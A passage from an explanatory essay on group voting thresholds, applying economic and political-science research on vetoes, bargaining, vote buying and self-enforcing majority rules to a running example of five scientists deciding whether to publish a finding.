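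Strulovici calls the risk of being stuck with the new option the "loser trap", and the risk that others will end an experiment that suits you "winner frustration". Under simple majority, both risks make a group stop experimenting sooner than a single decision maker would. Undecided members also ignore what the winners would lose if the experiment stopped, so in this model the group experiments less than would maximise its total welfare.

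In this example, simple majority prevents the group from trying separate projects. If separate projects need all five votes to continue, nobody can be trapped, so the group is willing to try them. But it keeps them only if they suit everyone, which happens in about one in 3,000 cases with p = 0.2 at the start. They would be better for the group as a whole whenever they suit at least three scientists, which happens in 5.8% of cases.

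When learning is slower, unanimity can also end the experiment sooner. Suppose a group of three has one known winner, and the risky option is worth 10 a year to winners while the safe one is worth 1 a year to everyone. Suppose also that successes arrive at ten times the rate at which members discount the future. Strulovici's equations then imply that under simple majority, the other two continue until each one's chance of being a winner falls to 1.1%. Under unanimity they stop at 3.9%, because even if one of them turned out to be a winner, the other could still end the experiment.

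Strulovici proves that for any two values of K, each serves the group better than the other in some circumstances, so no fixed K is best in every case. A threshold that rises on a schedule fixed in advance can achieve the best possible result. It lets the experiment start easily but continue only if enough winners appear.

Real groups may not need such careful design. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) tested a simplified version of the model in the laboratory. In theory, the best rule prevented members from voting during the intermediate stages of the experiment, but groups did better under simple majority.

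## How does a veto affect investment, holding out and bribery?

Members who gain from an action can offer those who lose from it money or favours on other issues in return for voting yes. Harstad (2003), in *Organizing Cooperation*, gives examples from the European Union, which set up its structural funds to compensate Britain for the common agricultural policy, and its cohesion funds to persuade Mediterranean members to accept the Single European Act.

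K determines how many losers the winners have to pay. Each of the five scientists can demand compensation at K = 5, but at K = 3 the group can ignore any two of them.

K has less effect on which actions the group takes. Suppose three scientists would each gain 10 from moving the laboratory and the other two would each lose 20. At K = 3, the three could outvote the two. But the losers would rather pay 35 in total than lose 40, and the winners would rather receive 35 than gain 30, so they can agree not to move. Harstad shows that if members know each other's stakes and bargaining is free, the group acts exactly when total gains exceed total losses, whatever K is. K still affects who pays whom, and therefore what members do before the vote.

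### Investing before the vote

Suppose the scientists will vote next year on buying a shared instrument. One of them can spend 3 on training now to make the instrument worth 10 more to her. At K = 5, all five have to agree on how to divide the cost. If they bargain on equal terms, each ends up with a fifth of the total gain. If she trains, her colleagues will know that she wants the instrument more and will ask her to pay more towards it. She would keep only 2 of the extra 10, less than the training would cost, so she doesn't train.

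Economists call this the hold-up problem. It gets worse as the group grows, and with 20 members she would keep only 0.5.

A lower K creates a reason to invest, because members want to be in the coalition that decides. Harstad (2005), in *Majority Rules and Incentives*, combines the two effects in a model of a large group:

1. The group chooses the share of votes, m = K/N, that a project needs.
2. Each member decides how much to invest. Investing x makes the project worth x more to her.
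3. Luck then raises or lowers the project's value, partly for everyone and partly for each member separately. If all members have invested the same amount, their values are spread evenly over a range of width μ.
4. A randomly chosen member forms a coalition with just enough votes. The coalition decides whether to go ahead and how much each member pays or receives. It can tax the other members until each is worse off by r than if nothing had happened. Beyond that point, they would defy the group.

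The coalition consists of the members who value the project most, since they need the least compensation. They bargain on equal terms and so get equal payoffs. If the project is worth V to the average member, everyone outside the coalition gets −r, and everyone inside gets (V + r(1 − m))/m. Being inside is therefore worth (V + r)/m more than being outside.

Once the coalition has formed, a member gains nothing from having invested. If she is inside, her partners bargain the extra value away from her, and if she is outside, the coalition taxes it away. Investment helps her only by improving her chance of getting in. Each extra unit raises that chance by 1/μ, so its expected return to her is (V + r)/(mμ) if the project goes ahead. Its value to the group is 1. The two are equal when

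m = (V + r)/μ

V is the expected value of a project that goes ahead, given the best level of investment. Members invest too little if the group requires a larger share of votes than this, and too much if it requires a smaller share.

For example, suppose a project is certain to go ahead and is worth 2 to the average member before any investment. Investing x costs x²/4, values are spread over a range of 10, and r is 2. The best investment is 2 per member, which makes V equal to 4, so the best share is (4 + 2)/10, or 60%. The model's equations give these results:

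| Share of votes required | Investment per member | Average gain after the cost of investing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 1.33 | 2.89 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 2.82 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 |

At 40%, members compete so hard to join the coalition that the cost of investing uses up all the value it adds. They end up no better off than under the veto rule, where nobody invests.

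The drop between 90% and 100% is partly due to the model's assumptions. As long as the coalition leaves somebody out, members near the bottom of the range have a reason to invest. Harstad notes that if individual luck follows a bell-shaped curve, few members are near the bottom, so investment falls smoothly to zero as the required share approaches 100%.

The best K also depends on other features of the group and the project:

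| Change | Best K | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The project is worth more | Higher | The coalition has more to share, so members compete harder to join it |
| The group can impose larger losses on outsiders | Higher | Being left out is worse |
| Members' values differ more | Lower | A little investment does less to improve a member's rank |
| Investment also benefits other members | Lower | Members need an extra incentive to invest |
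| Investment harms other members | Higher | Members need less incentive to invest |
| The proposer keeps more for herself | Lower | Ordinary coalition members gain less |
| A second chamber requires more votes | Lower | The second chamber already discourages investment |

If a quarter of each investment's benefit goes to other members, the best share in the example falls from 60% to 45%. Greater uncertainty about the project's overall value can raise or lower the best K.

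No K gives everyone the right incentive to invest if some members are almost certain to be in the coalition and others almost certain to be left out. Investing can't change whether these members are included, so they invest too little. Harstad suggests giving more votes to members who expect to gain less, which makes them more attractive as partners but means the group no longer has a K-majority rule.

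K can also influence whom members send to bargain for them. A representative who dislikes the project gets better terms, while one who likes it is more likely to get into the coalition. These advantages cancel out at the K that gives the right incentive to invest, provided investment affects only the member who makes it. If K is higher, members send representatives who are less keen on the project than they are, and the group rejects some worthwhile projects, while a lower K leads them to send keener representatives and the group to accept some bad projects.

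Some European practices fit the model. The EU has used qualified majorities for agricultural policy and structural funds, which mainly redistribute money, and unanimity for international agreements, which tend to benefit most members. But this doesn't show that countries invest differently under different rules, a question Harstad left to later research.

The results also depend on payments being possible. Without them, nobody can take away the return on a member's investment, so she invests the right amount under any K unless her investment affects others. K then affects which projects pass, as it did when members chose a rule before knowing their stakes.

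In some settings a lower K reduces investment. Cardona and Rubí-Barceló, in *Investments, Positive Externalities, and Majority Bargaining*, consider three people who bargain over a budget after each has had the chance to make investments that benefit the others. Replacing unanimity with simple majority makes investing less profitable, which helps because under unanimity they would invest too much. So before a group lowers K to encourage investment, it needs to know whether investing mainly improves a member's chance of joining the coalition.

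### Holding out when stakes are private

In Harstad's model, each member knows how much the project is worth to every member. In practice, a member who says she needs more compensation may be telling the truth or holding out for a better deal.

Suppose the five scientists can hire a technician by each paying 0.4. The technician is worth between 0 and 1 to each scientist, with every value equally likely and independent of the others. The average value is 0.5, so hiring is worthwhile on average. If each scientist votes in her own interest, she votes yes with probability 0.6.

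| Members | K | Chance that hiring is worthwhile for the group | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.00004 |

If the scientists share the cost equally, one who values the technician at 0.3 would lose 0.1, so she has a good reason to use her veto. Charging her less and charging more to those who gain most would address this, but a scientist who values the technician at 0.9 could then claim a value of only 0.3 to lower her own charge. Understating one's value is safer in a larger group, because one member's claim is less likely to stop the project.

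Payments can achieve little here, as a calculation from auction theory shows. To keep a member from understating her value, v, the group has to let her keep some of her gain. With these values, the group can collect on average at most what it would get if each member paid 2v − 1 whenever the project went ahead. Payments can therefore cover a cost of 0.4 each only if v averages at least 0.7 over the cases in which the project goes ahead.

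When five members each have a veto, the best possible payment scheme leads to hiring 15% of the time, compared with 8% under equal payments, even though hiring is worthwhile in 78% of cases. With 20 members, the average value is very rarely near 0.7, so the best scheme leads to hiring only about 0.2% of the time.

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies groups in which all members must agree to an action. Each member privately knows the action's value to them, and these values are independent. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group takes a worthwhile action falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everyone knows that the action is worthwhile for the group as a whole.

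A simple majority avoids the problem in this example by charging everyone 0.4 and overruling those who object. Since on average 60% of members gain, hiring becomes almost certain as the group grows. Winners gain 0.3 on average and losers lose 0.2, so the earlier formula for members who can't pay each other gives K = 2 and K = 3 as the best rules for five scientists.

Property owners can face the same problem as members with vetoes. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people can stop others from using a resource that it goes to waste. His example was Moscow after Soviet rule, where many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the street outside. Several bodies held rights over each shop, and a trader needed all of them to agree.

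### Dividing a gain

Even if everyone knows that an action is worthwhile, members can still disagree about how to divide the gain. The political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this problem in 1989. In their model, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and the group votes on it. If the proposal fails, the gain shrinks to a fraction δ of its size and the group tries again with a new random proposer.

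Before the next round, each of the N members expects an equal share of what is left, or δ/N of the current gain. She therefore accepts any offer of at least that much. The proposer needs K − 1 votes besides her own, so she offers δ/N to that many members and nothing to the rest. She keeps

1 − (K − 1)δ/N

If the gain shrinks by 10% after each failed proposal, a proposer among the five scientists keeps 64% of it at K = 3 and 28% at K = 5. Since anyone may become the proposer, each scientist's average share is 20% under every rule. A lower K makes her share riskier, because the proposer may leave her out. In this equilibrium the group accepts the first proposal under every K, so a veto causes no delay.

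Experiments have found more delay under unanimity than under majority rule. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013), 48 students at Oxford bargained in groups of three over how to divide £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed proposal. Under majority rule, 87% of first proposals had enough support to pass, compared with 70% under unanimity.

In theory, proposers would have kept about 70% under majority rule and 40% under unanimity, but they were more generous in practice. Under majority rule, most came to offer one person nothing and split the money roughly 60–40 with the other. Under unanimity, nearly everyone offered each person at least 30%.

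People also rejected low offers more often when they had a veto. When offered about 30%, the lowest share they should have accepted, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave them out.

But they didn't find this pattern consistently in a later experiment (Miller and Vanberg, 2014, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*). It had 101 participants in groups of three or seven, and the money shrank by half after each failure to agree.

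| Group | First proposals that could pass | Predicted share for the proposer | Average share proposers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 88% | 83% | 40% |
| Three, unanimity | 74% | 66% | 36% |
| Seven, majority | 75% | 76% | 25% |
| Seven, unanimity | 67% | 52% | 18% |

Unanimity again made proposals more likely to fail, but in groups of seven, people accepted 75% of offers below an equal share under unanimity and only 51% under majority rule. Having a veto seems to have made people easier to satisfy, but one refusal could still block a proposal. The safest conclusion is that unanimity causes delay because more people have to agree, whether or not each of them bargains harder.

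Unanimity can cause delay through longer discussion as well as repeated votes. In the experiment in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, members could talk before a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that bargaining would break down and leave them with less to share. Groups under unanimity still talked for longer. Blinder and Morgan's groups took no longer to reach unanimity, but they were looking for a right answer and had no money to divide.

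### When delay is useful

Suppose the five scientists can divide 100 now or 130 next year, and waiting itself costs them nothing. Each can expect 26 next year. At K = 5, a proposer who wants agreement now would have to offer the other four 26 each, or 104 in total, which is more than the group has, so they rightly wait. At K = 3, she needs only two others, so she can pay them 26 each and keep 48. She prefers this to an expected 26 next year, and the group loses 30 by agreeing too early.

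According to *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, the economists Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo showed in 2002 that majority rule is prone to this mistake when the amount to divide may grow. The members who make an early deal ignore what the others would have gained by waiting. In this example K = 4 also prevents the mistake, since three votes would cost the proposer 78 and leave her only 22.

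A group may also have to choose between two options when failing to agree is worse than either. *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2007) gives the example of a university department that will lose a post if it can't agree on a candidate. In the paper's model, each option needs the same number of votes to pass, and members can declare themselves neutral, which counts as support for both. Members with strong preferences insist on their favourite, and the others stay neutral to avoid a deadlock.

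There is always an equilibrium in which the side likely to be larger insists more. But if the smaller side is likely to have enough votes to block, and the group is large enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the smaller side insists more and wins more often. Under a two-thirds rule, this can happen if each member has a 40% chance of being on the smaller side. Groups of eight to ten are often large enough.

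A veto may not help the smaller side more than a lower K does. Eliaz and colleagues found that under unanimity, for some distributions of how strongly members feel, no equilibrium of this kind exists in a group of any size. A higher K makes it easier for the smaller side to block its opponents, but harder for it to get its own choice accepted.

### Buying votes

An outsider may also pay members for their votes. Suppose a company wants the five scientists to approve a proposal that would cost each of them $10,000. If it offers each scientist a fixed price for a yes vote, it must pay slightly more than $10,000 for each of K votes to be sure of approval. At K = 3 it spends about $30,000 and the proposal costs the scientists $50,000 in total, so a company that gains $40,000 would find the bribes worthwhile even though the proposal does more harm than good. At K = 5 it has to compensate everyone,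 so it buys approval only if it gains more than the scientists lose.

A cheaper method appears in Dal Bó (2007), *Bribing Voters*. The company offers each scientist $1 for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if her vote turns out to be decisive. At K = 3, a scientist can reason as follows:

- If fewer than two colleagues vote yes, the proposal fails whatever she does, so she may as well take the $1.
- If more than two vote yes, it passes whatever she does, so she may as well take the $1.
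- If exactly two vote yes, her own yes makes it pass and costs her $10,000, but the company pays her $10,001.

Each scientist is $1 better off voting yes in every case. All five vote yes, so no vote is decisive and the company pays only $5. They would all be better off if everyone refused, but each of them gains by breaking an agreement to refuse. Talking beforehand doesn't help unless they can make binding promises.

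Dal Bó shows that this works for a group of any size under any rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive when all members vote yes, so the company has to compensate each member in full for their losses. Members may hold out for more if they know how much the company stands to gain.

The company could instead want to block a proposal that would benefit each scientist by $10,000. Since blocking takes N − K + 1 votes, the same reasoning applies with the rules reversed:

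| K | Fixed price, to pass | Fixed price, to block | Extra pay for decisive votes, to pass | Extra pay for decisive votes, to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Almost nothing | $50,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 3 | $30,000 | $30,000 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 4 | $40,000 | $20,000 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Almost nothing |

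A veto therefore protects a group against bribes to act, but makes bribes to block very cheap. At K = 5, the company can offer two scientists $1 each to vote no, plus $10,000 to either of them if hers is the only no vote. Both vote no, so neither vote is decisive, and the company blocks a proposal worth $50,000 for $2.

Dal Bó suggests that such offers could help explain why American interest groups seem to spend so little on politics compared with what they get from it. One estimate puts the average ratio of benefits to spending at around 10,000 to 1. But low spending doesn't show how the groups got those benefits. The scheme also works only if members trust the company to pay $10,000 for a decisive vote and the company can see how everyone voted. A rival bidder can make capture expensive, though there may be no rival if approaching the members is costly.

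Secret ballots prevent the company from rewarding decisive votes. If it can see only whether the proposal passed, then at K = 3 it has to promise three scientists their full losses, about $30,000. But secrecy also hides who took a bribe. In a legislature, a member who votes publicly for a harmful proposal may lose her seat, and the company has to compensate her for that even if her vote isn't decisive. With five members and K = 3, if a seat is worth more than $15,000 to each member, public votes cost the company as much as secret ones. Public votes also let the public remove members who took bribes. Dal Bó therefore favours secret ballots in general elections, where voters answer to nobody, and public votes in legislatures whose members answer to well-informed voters.

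A group can also make bribery more expensive by letting its members switch to unanimity after hearing the company's offers. They vote on the switch in secret, so the company can't pay them directly for opposing it. If three of the five votes are enough to switch, the company has to compensate three members in full to prevent it, which costs about $30,000. If one vote is enough, it has to compensate all five, and harmful proposals no longer pass. But then any member who dislikes a proposal can demand unanimity and veto it, whether or not anyone has offered a bribe.

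## Will members accept a vote they lost, and keep the rule itself?

The results so far assume that the group does what the vote decides. But each of the five scientists has the finding and could post it online. If they vote three to two to withhold it, the K = 3 rule replaces unilateral action only if the two who lost stay silent.

Scientists who lost may change their minds after seeing the vote count. If all five voted according to their signals, and signals are right 70% of the time, two votes for publication out of five mean that it is good with probability 0.3. A losing scientist whose threshold is above 0.3 then no longer wants to publish, but one with a lower threshold or a career to advance still does.

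### Norms for holding back

For people who can each act alone, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": be less ready to act, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. A scientist may go on thinking that her colleagues are wrong, as long as she doesn't act on it. They suggest three norms that would have this effect:

- Defer to existing laws, customs or institutions, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
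- Push for a majority vote among those able to act, and follow the result.
- Act only if you judge that such a vote would favour action.

Deferring to institutions is the easiest norm to spread, because people already accept many institutions. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some thought could help weapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, though no law required it. But the norm fails where no institution covers everyone. If scientists in each country defer to their own national law, the most permissive country's law sets the limit for the whole world.

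People can also create an institution when they need one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. The microbiologists decided by consensus, but Bostrom and colleagues think a majority vote could serve the same purpose.

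A scientist can imagine the vote without communicating with anyone, which is useful when raising the question would give away the secret. However, she has to know something about her colleagues' views. Suppose she has only her own estimate of a finding's value, and findings are as likely to be good as bad. If her estimate is above zero, the true value is probably above zero too, and so are most of her colleagues' estimates. She will always predict a majority for her own side, so imagining the vote won't stop her from publishing. It can stop her only if she has other evidence that she is unusually optimistic, such as knowing that colleagues have had the same finding for months without publishing it.

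### Who gets a vote

An advantage of limiting the vote to those able to act is that they are often easy to identify, but they may be a biased sample. Scientists who thought a line of research too dangerous may never have learned its techniques, which leaves the vote to those who thought it worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case where two of the three people able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions affected are against. A vote among everyone affected might be fairer in that case.

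Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for denying a vote to some who are able to act. Suppose five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. If it voted, the fifth would influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom. Exclusion might also encourage nations to accept the result.

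Exclusion is a weak penalty, though. If the fifth nation favours the project, it goes ahead on its own whether or not it has a vote. If it opposes the project, three of the other four must vote in favour whether or not it is excluded, since three is a majority of both four and five. The fifth nation therefore loses no control over the outcome by being excluded, and the others need a better way to give it an incentive to comply.

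### When future votes are worth more than one defection

One such incentive is the prospect of future cooperation. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) studies countries that no outside authority can force to follow a vote. Suppose five countries vote repeatedly on joint actions, such as raising a common tariff. An action works only if all five take part, because imports could otherwise enter through any country that kept its tariff low. If it works, each supporter gains G and each opponent loses L. No country knows which side it will be on in later votes.

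With outside enforcement, the best K would still be given by the earlier formula, as the smallest whole number that is at least N × L/(G + L). Without outside enforcement, if the group voted only once, a member who opposed the action would never take part, so the group could act only when all five agreed.

Repeated votes give an opponent a reason to comply. If it defects, it avoids losing L now, but cooperation ends and it gets nothing from later votes. If it complies, it can expect an average payoff of U(K) from each later vote. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 at the next vote. All the later votes together are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), times U(K). The opponent therefore complies if

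L ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U(K)

Suppose G and L are both 1 and each country favours each action with probability 1/2, independently of the others. At K = 3 an action passes with three, four or five supporters, which happens in 10, 5 and 1 of the 32 possible patterns. The total gains are 1, 3 and 5, so the average payoff per country is

U(3) = (10 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 1 × 5)/(32 × 5) = 0.1875

For an opponent to comply, δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 1/0.1875, or 5.33, which means that δ must be at least 0.842. The same calculation for every K gives:

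| K | Average payoff per vote | Lowest δ at which losers comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.031 | Any |

With δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 1.69 at K = 3, more than the 1 a loser could save by defecting. With δ = 0.8 it is worth only 0.75, so majority rule breaks down and the countries can act only by unanimity.

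K = 4 doesn't work as a compromise. A country that loses the vote still loses 1, and it expects to gain less from future votes because the group will block more worthwhile actions. Maggi and Morelli prove that this holds generally in their model: the best rule that members will obey is either unanimity or the rule they would choose with outside enforcement. Unanimity may be a poor rule, but no member has to accept a loss under it. This argument for the veto is different from the arguments that it protects minorities or ensures that action requires strong evidence.

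The discount factor depends on patience, but it is also lower if a government may fall before the next vote and higher if votes are frequent. Countries that discount the future by 30% a year can't sustain K = 3 with two votes a year (δ = 0.837), but they can with three (δ = 0.888).

Majority rule is also easier to sustain among members who tend to agree, because they gain more from cooperating and so have more to lose by defecting. Suppose all five countries are on the same side in half of the votes, equally often for and against, and the other votes are as before. The average payoff at K = 3 rises to 0.344, and the discount factor needed to sustain the rule falls to 0.744.

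High stakes make compliance harder to sustain. If a country would lose 10 on one issue and later votes are ordinary, it complies only if δ is at least 0.982. A group may therefore do best with majority rule for routine matters and unanimity for sensitive ones. The EU does roughly this, requiring unanimity for foreign policy and for admitting new members. Compensating the losers would reduce their temptation to defect, but nobody can enforce those payments either.

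The model also fits the five scientists, because keeping a finding secret is a joint action that fails if one of them talks. If they expect to vote on many findings, with the same stakes and probabilities as the countries, those who wanted to publish but were outvoted will stay silent when δ is at least 0.842. Below that, a finding stays secret only if all five want it to, as under unilateral action. A vote for secrecy is least likely to hold for a once-in-a-career discovery, which may be the kind the group most needs to keep secret.

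These results rely on the threat of ending all cooperation after a defection. Carrying out that threat would hurt everyone, so the members would be tempted to forgive. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the defector instead, which hurts the others much less. An expelled scientist would not hear about new findings, though she could still publish the old ones.

Maggi and Morelli's model also predicts that a growing organisation may switch from unanimity to majority rule but never the other way. They point to the EU, which has moved to majority voting in several policy areas, and to the international standards organisation ISO, which switched in the 1970s. These cases fit the prediction, but there are few of them, and Maggi and Morelli built the model with them in mind.

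Real countries also differ in power and in how much they care about common problems. In *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, Caro-Burnett (2020) extends the model to unequal members and finds that the best self-enforcing rule gives them different voting weights. Under some conditions, that rule gives voting power to only a subset of countries at a given time, much as in the UN Security Council.

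Voting repeatedly can change how members vote, as well as what happens afterwards. In *Repeated Majority Voting*, Macé and Treibich find that members sometimes vote against their current preferences to serve the group's long-term interest. This can make majority voting considerably more efficient, and is another argument for supermajorities.

### Will the group keep its K?

Members who accept every result may still want a different K. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barberà and Jackson call a rule self-stable if no alternative would get the K votes needed to replace it.

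If members already know how they will vote on the next proposal, and K is a majority or more, there is little point in voting on K first. Supporters who are too few to pass the proposal are also too few to lower K. If they have enough votes to pass it, there are fewer than K opponents, so the opponents can't raise K.

Barberà and Jackson therefore study members who know only how likely they are to favour action. They assume these probabilities are independent and that everyone cares equally about getting her way. If the probabilities are equal and N is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, because it gives every member the best chance of getting her way, as in Rae and Taylor's result. This is true even if each scientist favours publication only 1% of the time.

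If the probabilities differ, there may be no self-stable rule at all. In Barberà and Jackson's example, three of five members favour change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. Their formula gives each member's chance of getting her way:

| K | Each of the first three | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 |
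| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 |

At K = 5, all five members prefer K = 4, so they can change the rule. At K = 4, everyone except the fifth prefers K = 3, and four votes are enough. At K = 3, the first three prefer K = 2, and three votes are enough. But at K = 2, the fourth and fifth members can use their two votes to raise K back to 3. K = 1 doesn't last either, since everyone prefers K = 2.

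The first three gain only 0.002 by moving from K = 3 to K = 2, so a small loss from the change itself would be enough to keep K = 3. A group can also set a separate, higher threshold for changing K. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing the rule, is always self-stable. In this example, requiring four votes out of five to change K is enough to keep K = 3, because only three members want to leave it.

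If changing a rule takes fewer votes than the rule itself requires, a group too small to win under the rule can still change it. California used to require two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000 voters reduced it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote, which was below both the old threshold and the new one.

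Even if a majority can't formally amend a rule, it could use its other powers to weaken it. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) points out that ordinary votes usually also cover budgets, appointments and emergencies.

In Barberà and Jackson's model, members who are more likely to want change prefer a lower K. Two votes in November 2026 are consistent with this. North Dakotans rejected a 60% threshold for constitutional amendments by about 56% to 44% (KFGO, *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution*, 2026). Missourians raised a threshold for their legislators, who now need 80% of both chambers to propose changing or repealing a citizen-led initiative (Kohler, *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led Initiatives*, 2026). Voters may want a lower K for changes they expect to support than for changes they expect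 to oppose, but distrust of politicians would explain the Missouri result just as well.

### Choosing a higher K for the future

A majority may also choose a supermajority rule for its own later decisions. Messner and Polborn explain why in *Voting on Majority Rules* (2004). The burdens of a reform often come before its benefits, so older people, who have less time to enjoy the benefits, are more likely to oppose it. Voters who expect to oppose more reforms as they age may therefore choose a rule that makes future reforms harder to pass.

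Suppose the members of a large organisation each serve for 40 years, with equal numbers at every stage, and they are choosing a rule for votes ten years from now. A quarter of them will have left by then, so they have no stake in the rule and abstain from choosing it. Of the rest, the median member has 25 years left now and will have 15 left then. She wants a reform to pass only if it is worthwhile for someone with 15 years left. In ten years, 62.5% of members will have more than 15 years left and so be keener on reform than she is, so she wants a threshold of 62.5%. Half of the other voters want a higher threshold and half want a lower one, so no alternative can beat hers by a majority.

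When the time comes, the median member will have 20 years left and would rather decide by simple majority. But if changing the rule also takes a 62.5% majority, a group too small to pass a reform will also be too small to lower the threshold.

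## Can a group keep the protection of a veto without its bad incentives?

A veto protects a member whom action would harm. If publishing a finding would make one of the five scientists lose her laboratory's licence, she can block it at K = 5 but not at K = 3. However, K = 5 also gives a veto to her four colleagues, who only have to judge whether publication would do good, and this distorts their votes. When signals are right 70% of the time and q = 0.5, strategic members withhold 49% of good findings when they have a veto and 16% under simple majority.

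Under unanimity, a scientist with mild doubts can register them only by blocking publication. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) analysed a rule that gives members separate votes for doubt and for harm. Each member votes yes, no or veto, and the group acts if more than half of the members vote yes and nobody vetoes. Their model assumes that the group wants to act only if action is good and harms none of its members. Any member may be someone who loses from action whether it is good or bad, and only she knows whether she is. The others want the group to act if action is good and not otherwise.

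### How each member votes

A harmed scientist always vetoes, because a no vote might not be enough to stop publication.

An unharmed scientist can affect the result only if nobody else vetoes. Since every harmed member vetoes, she can vote as if nobody is harmed. If the others vote their signals, she has two comparisons to make:

- Yes or no? This is the same choice as under simple majority, so she follows her own signal.
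- No or veto? This matters only if at least three colleagues vote yes. Even if her own signal is unfavourable, publication is then good with probability 0.7 or more, so a veto would probably block a good finding. She votes no.

The same reasoning applies if the group replaces the simple majority with the best K for its evidence threshold. Casting a veto instead of a no vote changes the result only if at least K colleagues vote yes, and K favourable signals are enough to justify action.

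Members do veto on evidence alone if unfavourable evidence is much stronger than favourable evidence. Suppose each scientist has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw if publication is bad and a 1% chance of a false alarm if it is good. Finding a flaw multiplies the odds against publication by 30, and four colleagues finding nothing divides them by only about 4. If the odds started even, they are now about 7.5 to 1 against, so the scientist who found the flaw should veto. Unanimity works equally well in this case.

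### Five scientists, one of whom may be harmed

Suppose the fifth scientist has a 20% chance of being harmed by publication. Her colleagues know this probability, but only she knows whether she would be harmed. In the table, publishing a finding that would harm a member counts as an error, even if the finding is good.

| Rule | Publishes a bad finding, nobody harmed | Withholds a good finding, nobody harmed | Publishes when she is harmed | Overall chance of error |
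|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.368 | 0.204 |
| Unanimity | 0.178 | 0.488 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Majority with veto | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0 | 0.130 |

Majority with veto matches simple majority when nobody is harmed and matches unanimity when somebody is. Without it, the group would have to choose between the other two rules by estimating how likely harm is, because unanimity makes fewer errors than simple majority only if the fifth scientist's chance of being harmed is above about 32%.

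### Why the rule does at least as well as unanimity

If any member is harmed, she blocks action under both rules, so the results are the same.

If nobody is harmed, all members want the same outcome. They could reproduce any result of unanimity by never voting no, or any result of simple majority by never vetoing, so their best strategy is at least as good as the best one under either rule. That strategy is also an equilibrium, as in Armstrong's argument about members who share the same values. Bouton and colleagues get the equilibrium result from a 1998 theorem by Andrew McLennan.

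The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but members might not reach it. If nobody ever votes no, a single no vote can't change the result, so members may keep choosing only between yes and veto. The group then does exactly as well as under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this second equilibrium unlikely because it is unstable. If members with unfavourable signals occasionally vote no by mistake, others with unfavourable signals start to prefer no to yes.

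Majority with veto is also at least as good as unanimity for each member after she has learned her signal and whether she would be harmed. A harmed scientist is equally safe under both rules. If nobody is harmed, a scientist with an unfavourable signal can expect the group to be right 70% of the time under unanimity and 84% under majority with veto. For one with a favourable signal, the figures are 63% and 84%. A group that needs unanimity to change its rules could therefore adopt majority with veto, since no member would have a reason to object.

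The model leaves out discussion. If members could talk before voting, a harmed member would have no reason to lie about the evidence under either rule, because she could veto anyway. Under simple majority, she would have a reason to claim that her signal was unfavourable even if it wasn't. This doesn't contradict Austen-Smith and Feddersen's finding that a veto discourages honesty, because their members apply different standards to the same evidence, while the unharmed members here share one standard.

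### The laboratory test

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested the rule with 864 people at the University of Bonn. Groups of nine guessed whether a computer had picked a blue or a red jar, and each member privately saw one ball from it. Red was the default, so choosing blue corresponded to acting. Everyone earned more if the group was right.

In one setting, a ball was the same color as its jar 70% of the time. In the other, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of the balls in the red jar were red, so a single red ball was enough reason to choose red. Each session used one rule and one setting for 50 rounds. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds, with the theory's predictions in brackets.

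| Rule | Equally strong signals | One red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
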